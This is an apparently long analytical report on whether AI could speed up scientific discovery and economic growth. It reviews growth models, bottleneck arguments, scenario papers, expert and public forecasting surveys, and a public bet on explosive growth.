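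An extra day of warning is a large gain by historical standards. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that weather forecasts had been improving by about one day per decade. Their figure is for weather in general, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI brought about a decade's usual improvement within a few years. This was possible because AI models learn from decades of existing weather records and can be tested against every new storm.

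In both examples, AI does the job itself, reading a scan or predicting a storm. The claim about a research multiplier instead requires AI to speed up the invention of new treatments and technologies. No treatment discovered by an AI research agent has yet completed the full course of trials, so medicine has no direct evidence either way.

### The argument that AI could slow science down

In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argued that producing research faster might make matters worse. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 only half were. They compare the push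 for more output to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

They argue that the bottleneck is scientists' limited attention. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of the papers in a large field, so readers stick to the ones that are already famous and overlook truly new ideas. Universities reward people for publishing often, which encourages safe projects. AI makes papers easier to write, so there are even more to read.

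Their second worry is errors. Earlier machine-learning methods had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI found none that had produced a clinically useful tool. Scientists rarely check one another's code, and wrong results can stand for years while others build on them.

The third concerns understanding. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more corrections to their theory. An AI that predicts well might likewise help a field keep a bad theory for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about structures called foliations that others left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

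A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum page objected that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas predictions of a century of progress in a decade concern future systems that would be very different. This is a fair objection to using the essay as a forecast. If AI systems could read every paper, spot the good ones and test them, human attention would no longer be the bottleneck.

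The events of late 2026 support parts of both positions. AI did far more than increase the number of papers, since it solved problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians. Lean also resolves the worry about errors wherever people use it. But attention did run short. Buzzard looked through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Woit complains in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians reward solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI got the rewards without providing the understanding.

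How much that matters depends on the field. Understanding is much of the point of pure mathematics, but a patient benefits from a drug that works even if nobody knows why. The essay's explanation for the slowdown is also open to dispute. If good ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, progress per paper would fall even if everyone had time to read everything, and more research effort would still help. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown, because new fields with easy problems keep emerging.

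### Signs of a tenfold pace

A real tenfold speedup should show up in measures that existed before AI and that nobody can raise just by writing more. The table's figures for the usual pace are approximate.

| Field | Usual pace | Tenfold pace | Early sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A few landmark results a year | Dozens a year, even after the backlog of old problems has shrunk | Mathematicians reusing ideas from AI proofs |
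| Basic biology | About one major discovery a year, by Amodei's count | About ten a year | New laboratory methods that other groups quickly adopt |
| Medicine | About 50 new drugs approved a year in the United States | About 500, with benefits at least as large | More drugs entering trials and a higher share succeeding |
| Materials | Often 10 to 20 years from discovery to product | One or two years | Manufacturers testing AI-designed materials at scale |
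| Weather | About one extra day of useful forecast per decade | About one extra day a year | Large gains continuing from season to season |
| Particle physics | Very few new particles or forces in a generation | Several per decade | New findings in existing data that experiments then confirm |

Mathematics has probably already reached the tenfold pace for solved problems, though it will take several years to know whether that lasts. Weather forecasting has made one jump of the right size but would have to keep making such jumps to sustain a tenfold pace. The other fields in the table show no sign of that pace yet in the final measure.

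In medicine that measure will respond slowly, because a drug that an AI system proposed in 2026 would normally reach patients in the 2030s. The earlier stages are more informative for now. AI could fill trials with poor candidates, so the number of drugs entering trials has to be multiplied by the share that succeed. If three times as many drugs entered trials and the success rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, approvals would eventually go up ninefold. If the success rate fell to 3 per cent instead, the same tripling would produce slightly fewer approvals than before.

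Published failures would make all of these signs easier to read. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to name the thousands of problems that its model tried and could not solve. Anyone could then give the next model the same problems and count how many it solved. Drug developers could similarly register the candidates that an AI system recommends before testing any of them, along with a set that human experts chose for the same disease.

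## Converting faster science into economic growth

A discovery adds to economic growth only when somebody uses it to produce more or better goods and services. That takes factories, training and time, so science could advance ten times faster without incomes growing ten times faster.

Fitting a century of 2 per cent income growth into a decade would require growth of about 22 per cent a year, since each year would have to match ten years of compound growth at 2 per cent. "Tenfold growth" can mean roughly this, a growth rate ten times higher, or it can mean income ten times higher, which takes 116 years at 2 per cent a year.

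| Income compared with today | Yearly growth to get there in 10 years | Yearly growth to get there in 15 years | Time needed at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.2% | 4.7% | 35 years |
| 7.2 times | 21.9% | 14.1% | 100 years |
| 10 times | 25.9% | 16.6% | 116 years |
| 100 times | 58.5% | 35.9% | 233 years |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. To make people ten times as rich, growth that climbed steadily from today's 2 per cent would have to reach about 33 per cent a year by the end of the 15 years.

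### Weak links in the whole economy

Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, in which slow tasks hold back the whole project, also works for an economy. Architects who design houses a hundred times faster do not add many houses if there are too few electricians to wire them. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the formula is

1/Y = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task ÷ output of the task)

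where Y is total output. Suppose AI makes output unlimited for tasks that account for a share s of all spending. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original total, so output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. That assumes the people who used to do those tasks now do nothing. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, output there rises by another factor of 1/(1 − s), and total output reaches 1/(1 − s)² times its old level.

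| Share of the economy with unlimited output | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, freed workers and equipment move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02× | 1.04× | 1.01× | 1.03× |
| 30% | 1.43× | 2.04× | 1.17× | 1.66× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |

The top row roughly describes software, which *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts at about 2 per cent of US GDP. Unlimited free software of the kinds people buy today would give the country a one-time gain of a few per cent. Software that took over the work of accountants or drivers would add more, but the calculation would then have to use a larger share of the economy.

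Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited output of half the work people do, which accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they find that GDP would rise by only 18 per cent (the exact figure is nearer 19). This calculation leaves the people who did that work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain would be about 48 per cent.

These all limit the level of output, and growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches those limits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that economists often cite bottlenecks as a reason to expect ordinary growth, even though the same bottlenecks allow large one-off gains. The doubling of output in the middle row adds 2.4 per cent a year if it takes thirty years and 15 per cent a year if it takes five.

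However, a one-off gain raises growth only for a time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares some inventions to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. The dynamo, by contrast, led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope improved research itself. The case for lasting fast growth from AI depends on AI having at least one of these further effects.

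### How fast machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They had ChatGPT's research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

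From this they calculate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the country would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity. This is good evidence for weak links if ChatGPT's estimates are right. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap in productivity growth between machines and people in private business almost disappears.

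Their model gives a simple rule for growth. As long as the share of income going to owners of capital stays roughly constant,

growth in income per person ≈ yearly improvement in people's own work + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Since 1950, x has averaged about 1.7 per cent. With σ at 0.3, that accounts for growth of 2.4 per cent a year, slightly more than the country has had.

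Under the same rule, a century of income growth in a decade would require machines to take over about 13 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, or roughly three quarters of them in ten years. This assumes, as Jones and Tonetti do, that people's own work improves by 0.5 per cent a year. With σ at 0.5, the ten-year share would be a little over 60 per cent. This is possible under the rule, but it is more than seven times the historical pace.

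Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which research and automation reinforce each other. New ideas make machines more productive, machines take over more tasks in production and research, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for more research. They run two cases, using a parallel-effort exponent (λ) of 1 and a fishing-out exponent (β) of 3.

| | AI continues historical patterns | AI breaks with the past |
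|---|---|---|
| Model for the whole economy | Private business since 1950 | The computer industry |
| Machines' yearly gain over people at each task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% after ten years, nearly 10% after twenty |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite within about 40 years, unless some tasks always need people |

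No economy can have infinite income, so that result only means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equations stops it. The fast case starts in 2020 with growth about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as the number of years after growth departs from its past trend.

Growth eventually explodes if a measure of increasing returns, similar to the return r for AI software, exceeds the same threshold of 1. The measure is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. A small change in the assumptions would therefore push the slow case over the threshold, but the acceleration would take so long that nobody alive today would notice much difference. In the slow case, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3 per cent of tasks always need people.

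### Objections to learning from the past

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks Jones and Tonetti's model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. The model contains nothing specific to AI, and its parameter values come from decades in which AI did very little.

One of Coey's objections is that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, whereas real companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks. This should matter, because a scarce task takes a growing share of spending, which raises the reward for automating it. But health care and construction have offered large rewards for automation for decades, and the historical data already include whatever effort those rewards attracted.

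Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from everything else. AI might also change the exponents by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better directions. Jones and Tonetti already set λ at the value for research with no duplication, so AI has more room to change β. If AI made the next idea easier to find, growth would accelerate sooner in both of their cases.

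Two more suggestions concern the bottleneck tasks. Coey proposes adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti would count such workers as capital, so the change would matter only if they could do the bottleneck tasks. Better machines might also make people more productive at those tasks without replacing them, as when a nurse uses AI to monitor more patients. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of help because it assumes that a machine either does a task or does not.

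Their two cases use the same σ, and most of the difference between 2.5 per cent growth and explosive growth comes from how fast machines improve. People who disagree about future growth may therefore agree entirely about weak links and disagree only about how long humans will remain the weak links.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the United States that extend only to 2030, and attaches no probability to any of them. Each starts from the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

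| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2 per cent without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

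In the middle column, the productivity gain of 57 per cent is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour earns 60 per cent of income, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 per cent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 per cent, because AI also makes capital more profitable, and the stock of machines and buildings grows to nearly 14 per cent above its normal path.

In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, based on an internal model. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that this figure comes from the extreme scenario of three and is not a prediction. The other two scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion.

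The last row of the table matters most for claims about faster science. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 per cent a year in 2030 instead of 1.67, a research multiplier of about 1.2. AI produces 15 per cent growth in that scenario almost entirely by doing existing work more cheaply. Extra research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in all three scenarios.

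Korinek and colleagues keep research's share of GDP the same with or without AI, so in the extreme scenario research effort rises by about a third because GDP does. Each extra 1 per cent of research effort eventually adds about 0.35 per cent to the stock of ideas. A third more effort therefore adds about 10 per cent to the stock in the long run, but this takes decades, and very little of it arrives by 2030.

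Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out the step that matters most to people who expect a century of progress in a decade, in which new ideas could improve AI itself and better AI could then do far more research. The scenarios can include any such gains only as assumptions about productivity. The model also excludes advances in robotics and further improvement in machines already in use before 2024. Korinek and colleagues say their figures for research are likely to be a lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, more than one outside reviewer also thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

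If the research multiplier is ten instead, the same equations imply that the stock of ideas would grow by nearly 17 per cent a year, and income per worker would eventually grow at about the same rate. But the model assumes that an idea makes people more productive at everything they do. Real discoveries have narrower effects. A new cancer drug, for example, does not increase a restaurant's output.

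### How growth could become explosive

The word "explosive" has several meanings in this debate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021) uses it for growth in world output above 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu mean growth about ten times faster than in today's richest economies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls growth explosive if the growth rate keeps rising, whatever its level.

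Korinek also co-wrote that last paper. Its results are much more dramatic than those of the Anthropic scenarios because it includes the feedback they leave out. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, so better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software. Extra output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

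According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive only if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. This condition is not met in an ordinary economy, because extra machines add less and less output without extra workers to use them. It can be met if AI lets machines replace the workers.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Simulated growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, for the same reason as in Jones and Tonetti's model. A weak link limits output only until the task is automated, so the limit keeps rising as long as machines keep taking over the scarcest tasks.

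The six-year figure calls for caution because the simulation relies heavily on software research continuing to accelerate, and most estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it would. The 5 per cent share of other tasks is also more demanding than it sounds, because it would have to include tasks that are holding those sectors back.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found something similar with a different model. Growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI had automated 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year once it had automated 50 to 70 per cent. The result surprised the people who ran the model. By Jones and Tonetti's count, American business automated nearly half of its tasks without any such effect, but did so over 73 years, from 1950 to 2023.

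Automating research may not be the most direct way to raise growth. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production could raise growth sharply by itself, while automating research alone might not. AI scientists would still depend on people outside the laboratory to build, install and use what they invent.

### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

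Moll and Imas think that economic growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related forecast. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing rapidly, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, but they think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once.

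Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of human tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. In their extreme scenario, the 1.4 per cent rises to 30 per cent in three and a half years. That is roughly a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, not far below the pace needed for a century of growth in a decade. In late 2025, only 18 per cent of American firms used AI.

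People must also keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. Suppose a product accounts for 10 per cent of spending, σ is 0.5, and AI increases output of it a hundredfold. Total output rises by 11 per cent, but the product becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to about 0.1 per cent. Another hundredfold increase then adds only about 0.1 per cent to total output. Most of the money once spent on the product has moved to things that are still scarce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

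Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Investment is a more severe limit than it sounds. If machines did all the work, the economy would grow at

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

With Jones and Tonetti's starting values of investment at 20 per cent of output, 40 cents of output per dollar of capital and 5 per cent depreciation, growth would be only 3 per cent a year. Reaching 20 per cent would require either capital about three times as productive or investment of over 60 per cent of output. Binder's forecast of output doubling every year assumes that most output goes into building more machines. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce a slump in which people lose their jobs, spend less and so put others out of work. In their extreme scenario total wages barely rise, so nearly all the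 extra demand would have to come from owners of capital and from investment.

Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. A single attack would have to stop the entire economy for about 16 days to cut one year's growth from 15 per cent to 10. Repeated smaller attacks might do more harm by making companies afraid to let AI run important systems, and slower adoption would undermine the assumption of fast automation.

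Finally, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology itself grows explosively. Double-digit growth may not require this, since the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 per cent with hardly any acceleration in research. Sustaining such growth for a decade without new technology would be much harder, because there would be little existing work left to automate.

The assumptions behind a forecast of faster growth are linked, so they are more likely to all hold than if they were independent. If AI automated most work quickly, it would probably automate much of research too, and high profits would attract investment. By comparison, five independent assumptions with a 70 per cent chance each would all hold only 17 per cent of the time. Doubts about spending and scarce physical inputs are harder to answer this way, because better AI does not make people want a robot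 to teach their children or increase the amount of copper in the ground.

### What GDP leaves out

Even if the economists who expect modest growth are right, science could benefit people far more than GDP growth reflects, because GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, for example, has no price, so it adds nothing to GDP directly.

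National accounts generally value research at its cost. If AI cut the cost of each discovery by 90% and laboratories made five times as many discoveries, recorded spending on research would fall by half.

GDP also misses much of the value of medical progress. Suppose a disease costs $50,000 a year to treat and a new drug cures it for $1,000. Spending on the disease falls sharply, and patients spend the money on something else. Statisticians try to adjust prices for better quality, but prices don't capture most of the value of being well. A treatment that gave retired people ten more healthy years could even lower GDP per person, because it would increase the number of people who are no longer working.

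Moll and Imas agree that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value people get from using AI at home, most of which GDP does not count. Someone who gets a correct diagnosis or a free maths lesson from a chatbot may be much better off without buying anything.

GDP can also make AI look more productive than it is. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that huge spending on AI infrastructure counts towards GDP immediately, whether or not the investment pays off. But companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as an ordinary expense instead of an investment, and statisticians treat chips as ordinary components although much of their value is in the design. The figures can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate the benefits that spread to the rest of the economy. Central banks that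 rely on them may raise interest rates too far or cut them too soon.

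## Reading growth forecasts and why they disagree

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of more than 400. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen, ranging from an extra 0.07 per cent a year to an extra 30 per cent.

These figures measure different things. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu, is for total factor productivity over ten years. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 per cent is for labour productivity over a ten-year period that begins once businesses have widely adopted AI. The 18 per cent figure is for a scenario in which AI becomes able to do all human work within 20 years. The 30 per cent is the total growth of world output by 2035 in a model from Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect American growth to average that much over the next decade.

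Before comparing two forecasts, it helps to know who made them, what they assume about AI and which years they cover. It also matters whether a number is the forecaster's middle estimate or only an outcome they consider possible.

### A survey of economists, AI experts and the public

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to answer all these questions. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average.

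*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, describes the respondents as "leading economists", which overstates their prominence. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and continent, which made little difference.

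Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer and write prize-worthy books, and robots can help in any home or factory.

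An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but businesses did not have to be using it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. The median for the rapid scenario was only 10 per cent, because a few economists gave it a high probability and raised the average.

The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

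| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2045–49, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid | Typical 80% range for 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

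The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, even though it looks like a forecast of no change. Those eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The economists expected AI to help growth, but they also expected slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to limit it.

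The last column shows the range of growth a typical respondent expected, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below the range and the same chance of growth above it. An economist who saw a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 per cent if rapid progress happened, was giving a 1.4 per cent chance to both happening. Pooling each group's answers widens the range, because respondents also disagreed with one another. The top of the range then rises to 8.4 per cent for the economists and 10 per cent for the AI experts, the level at which Karger and colleagues capped the answers.

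The first period ends a year before AI has to meet the description of rapid progress, and the second begins 15 years later, so a boom that doubled the size of the economy in the 2030s and then ended would appear in neither. Karger and colleagues calculate that US output would be $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion under the economists' overall forecast, but they assume that growth changes at a steady rate between the two periods.

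The economists also expected wealth to become more concentrated. The richest tenth of American households owned 71.2 per cent of the country's wealth in 2023. Their median forecast for 2050 was 75 per cent, or 80 per cent with rapid progress, which would be the highest share since 1939. Superforecasters expected about 75 per cent in both cases. With rapid progress, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent, and attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

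These economists forecast that rapid progress would raise the median household's income in 2050 from about $93,000 to $100,000, after inflation. An economy 25 per cent larger would therefore leave the typical household only 7 per cent better off. The comparison is rough because it combines answers to separate questions, but the economists evidently expected most of the extra output to go to other people.

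### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share for 2025–29 growth | Share for 2045–49 growth |
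|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the level AI will reach | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level AI will reach | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economists' disagreements with one another were almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2 per cent of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but that figure is the sum of the last two rows of the table, and most of it is individual uncertainty.

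The 0.3 per cent is so small because the economists thought rapid progress would make only a modest difference to growth. A quarter of them put its probability at 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter at 20 per cent or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 per cent raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2025–29, assuming rapid progress, ran from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a difference of 1.6 points.

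This is good evidence about how these economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about how economists disagree with AI developers, which was Cunningham's subject. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people can both expect it while imagining AI with very different capabilities. It also describes AI only in 2030, so if one economist expects AI to keep improving until 2050 and another expects it to stall, the calculation counts their disagreement as one about economics.

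Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, but think this had little effect. Most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic of radical change, suggests that the disagreement comes more from different beliefs about how the world works than from different beliefs about AI. This would explain why years of argument have changed so few minds, and it fits the survey better than Cunningham's explanation does.

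Some of the disagreement may be about what GDP measures. Philip Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP is a good guide to which countries are prosperous today, but a poor guide to which of two possible futures would be better. He thinks we should often hope for the future with slower GDP growth. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to transform people's lives and still predict modest GDP growth.

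### Developers' figures and a bet on growth

AI developers often give much higher figures for growth. Moll and Imas cite Amodei's statement that AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 per cent a year, and an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says it could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. They also quote an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 per cent a year, but two doublings in the decade would need only about 15 per cent a year.

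Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wrote "could", so their figures are not middle estimates. The survey's AI experts saw roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 per cent or more if progress was rapid. Someone with that view might say that growth "could" reach 10 per cent and still forecast 5.3 per cent. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, argues that most of the divide between economists and technologists disappears once both have to make actual forecasts.

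That may be true of Amodei's figure, but it is harder to defend for Aschenbrenner's, because growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would make the economy nearly 14 times larger. The survey also included only 27 people from AI companies, who may not share the views of their companies' leaders.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet, agreed in August, that makes the disagreement more precise. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 on very fast growth, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession does not count.

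The odds imply a 20 per cent chance of such growth, but this may not be anyone's forecast. To expect a profit, people betting on fast growth must think the chance is higher than 20 per cent, and people betting against it must think it is lower. We can't tell from the stakes how much higher or lower their estimates are.

Moll could also win the bet and still be wrong about growth. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline. If the economy instead grew by 12 per cent a year, Amodei would have been right, but Moll would still win. Even in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, where GDP grows by 15.4 per cent in 2030, the bet would be close once population growth was subtracted.

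### How forecasters arrive at their numbers

Many forecasters start with a historical base rate, meaning how often something has happened or how fast it has usually gone. The result depends on the period they choose. The past 150 years of American growth suggest about 2 per cent a year. Coefficient Giving also considered the past 10,000 years, over which world growth has accelerated greatly, which makes further acceleration less surprising. In a review of that work, Benjamin Jones objected that growth rates have risen by about 3 percentage points in the past, but never by 30.

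Economic models make their assumptions explicit, but their results can depend almost entirely on those assumptions. Acemoglu's calculation, as Cunningham summarises it, starts from an estimate that AI can affect 20 per cent of American work tasks. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27 per cent, which, after allowing for labour's share of total costs, would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

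The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence differently, and got 0.68 per cent a year, nearly ten times his estimate. Forecasts from the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation of his result. The Penn Wharton forecast also leaves out new products and better quality, which are much of what faster science would bring.

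AI developers more often extend a trend, such as growth in models' abilities or in computing power. This accounts for recent progress, which historical averages may miss. The usual mistake is to assume that a trend in one thing, such as AI's abilities, will carry over to another, such as GDP.

Panels of experts reduce the effect of any one person's mistakes, but not of mistakes that most of the panel share. An expert's answers may also be inconsistent with each other. To calculate the variance, Karger and colleagues had to discard between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because combining these economists' overall forecasts with their forecasts for rapid progress could imply a negative variance for the remaining scenarios, which is impossible.

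### Commercial interest and closeness to the technology

In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement suspects that AI experts' higher growth forecasts are partly "talking your own book", or promoting something you stand to profit from. Anthropic's October 2026 report *The AI Expectations Gap* helps show how far the company's own employees differ from everyone else.

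NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* describes a report comparing 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults, both surveyed in August. Ninety-one per cent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The public figure was 44 per cent in another survey in September. Employees expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28 per cent.

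Anthropic employees and the public largely agreed about present-day AI. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public.

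If the employees were simply advertising, they would probably also have exaggerated what Anthropic's current products can do. They could still be biased, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the company's value depends on that expectation.

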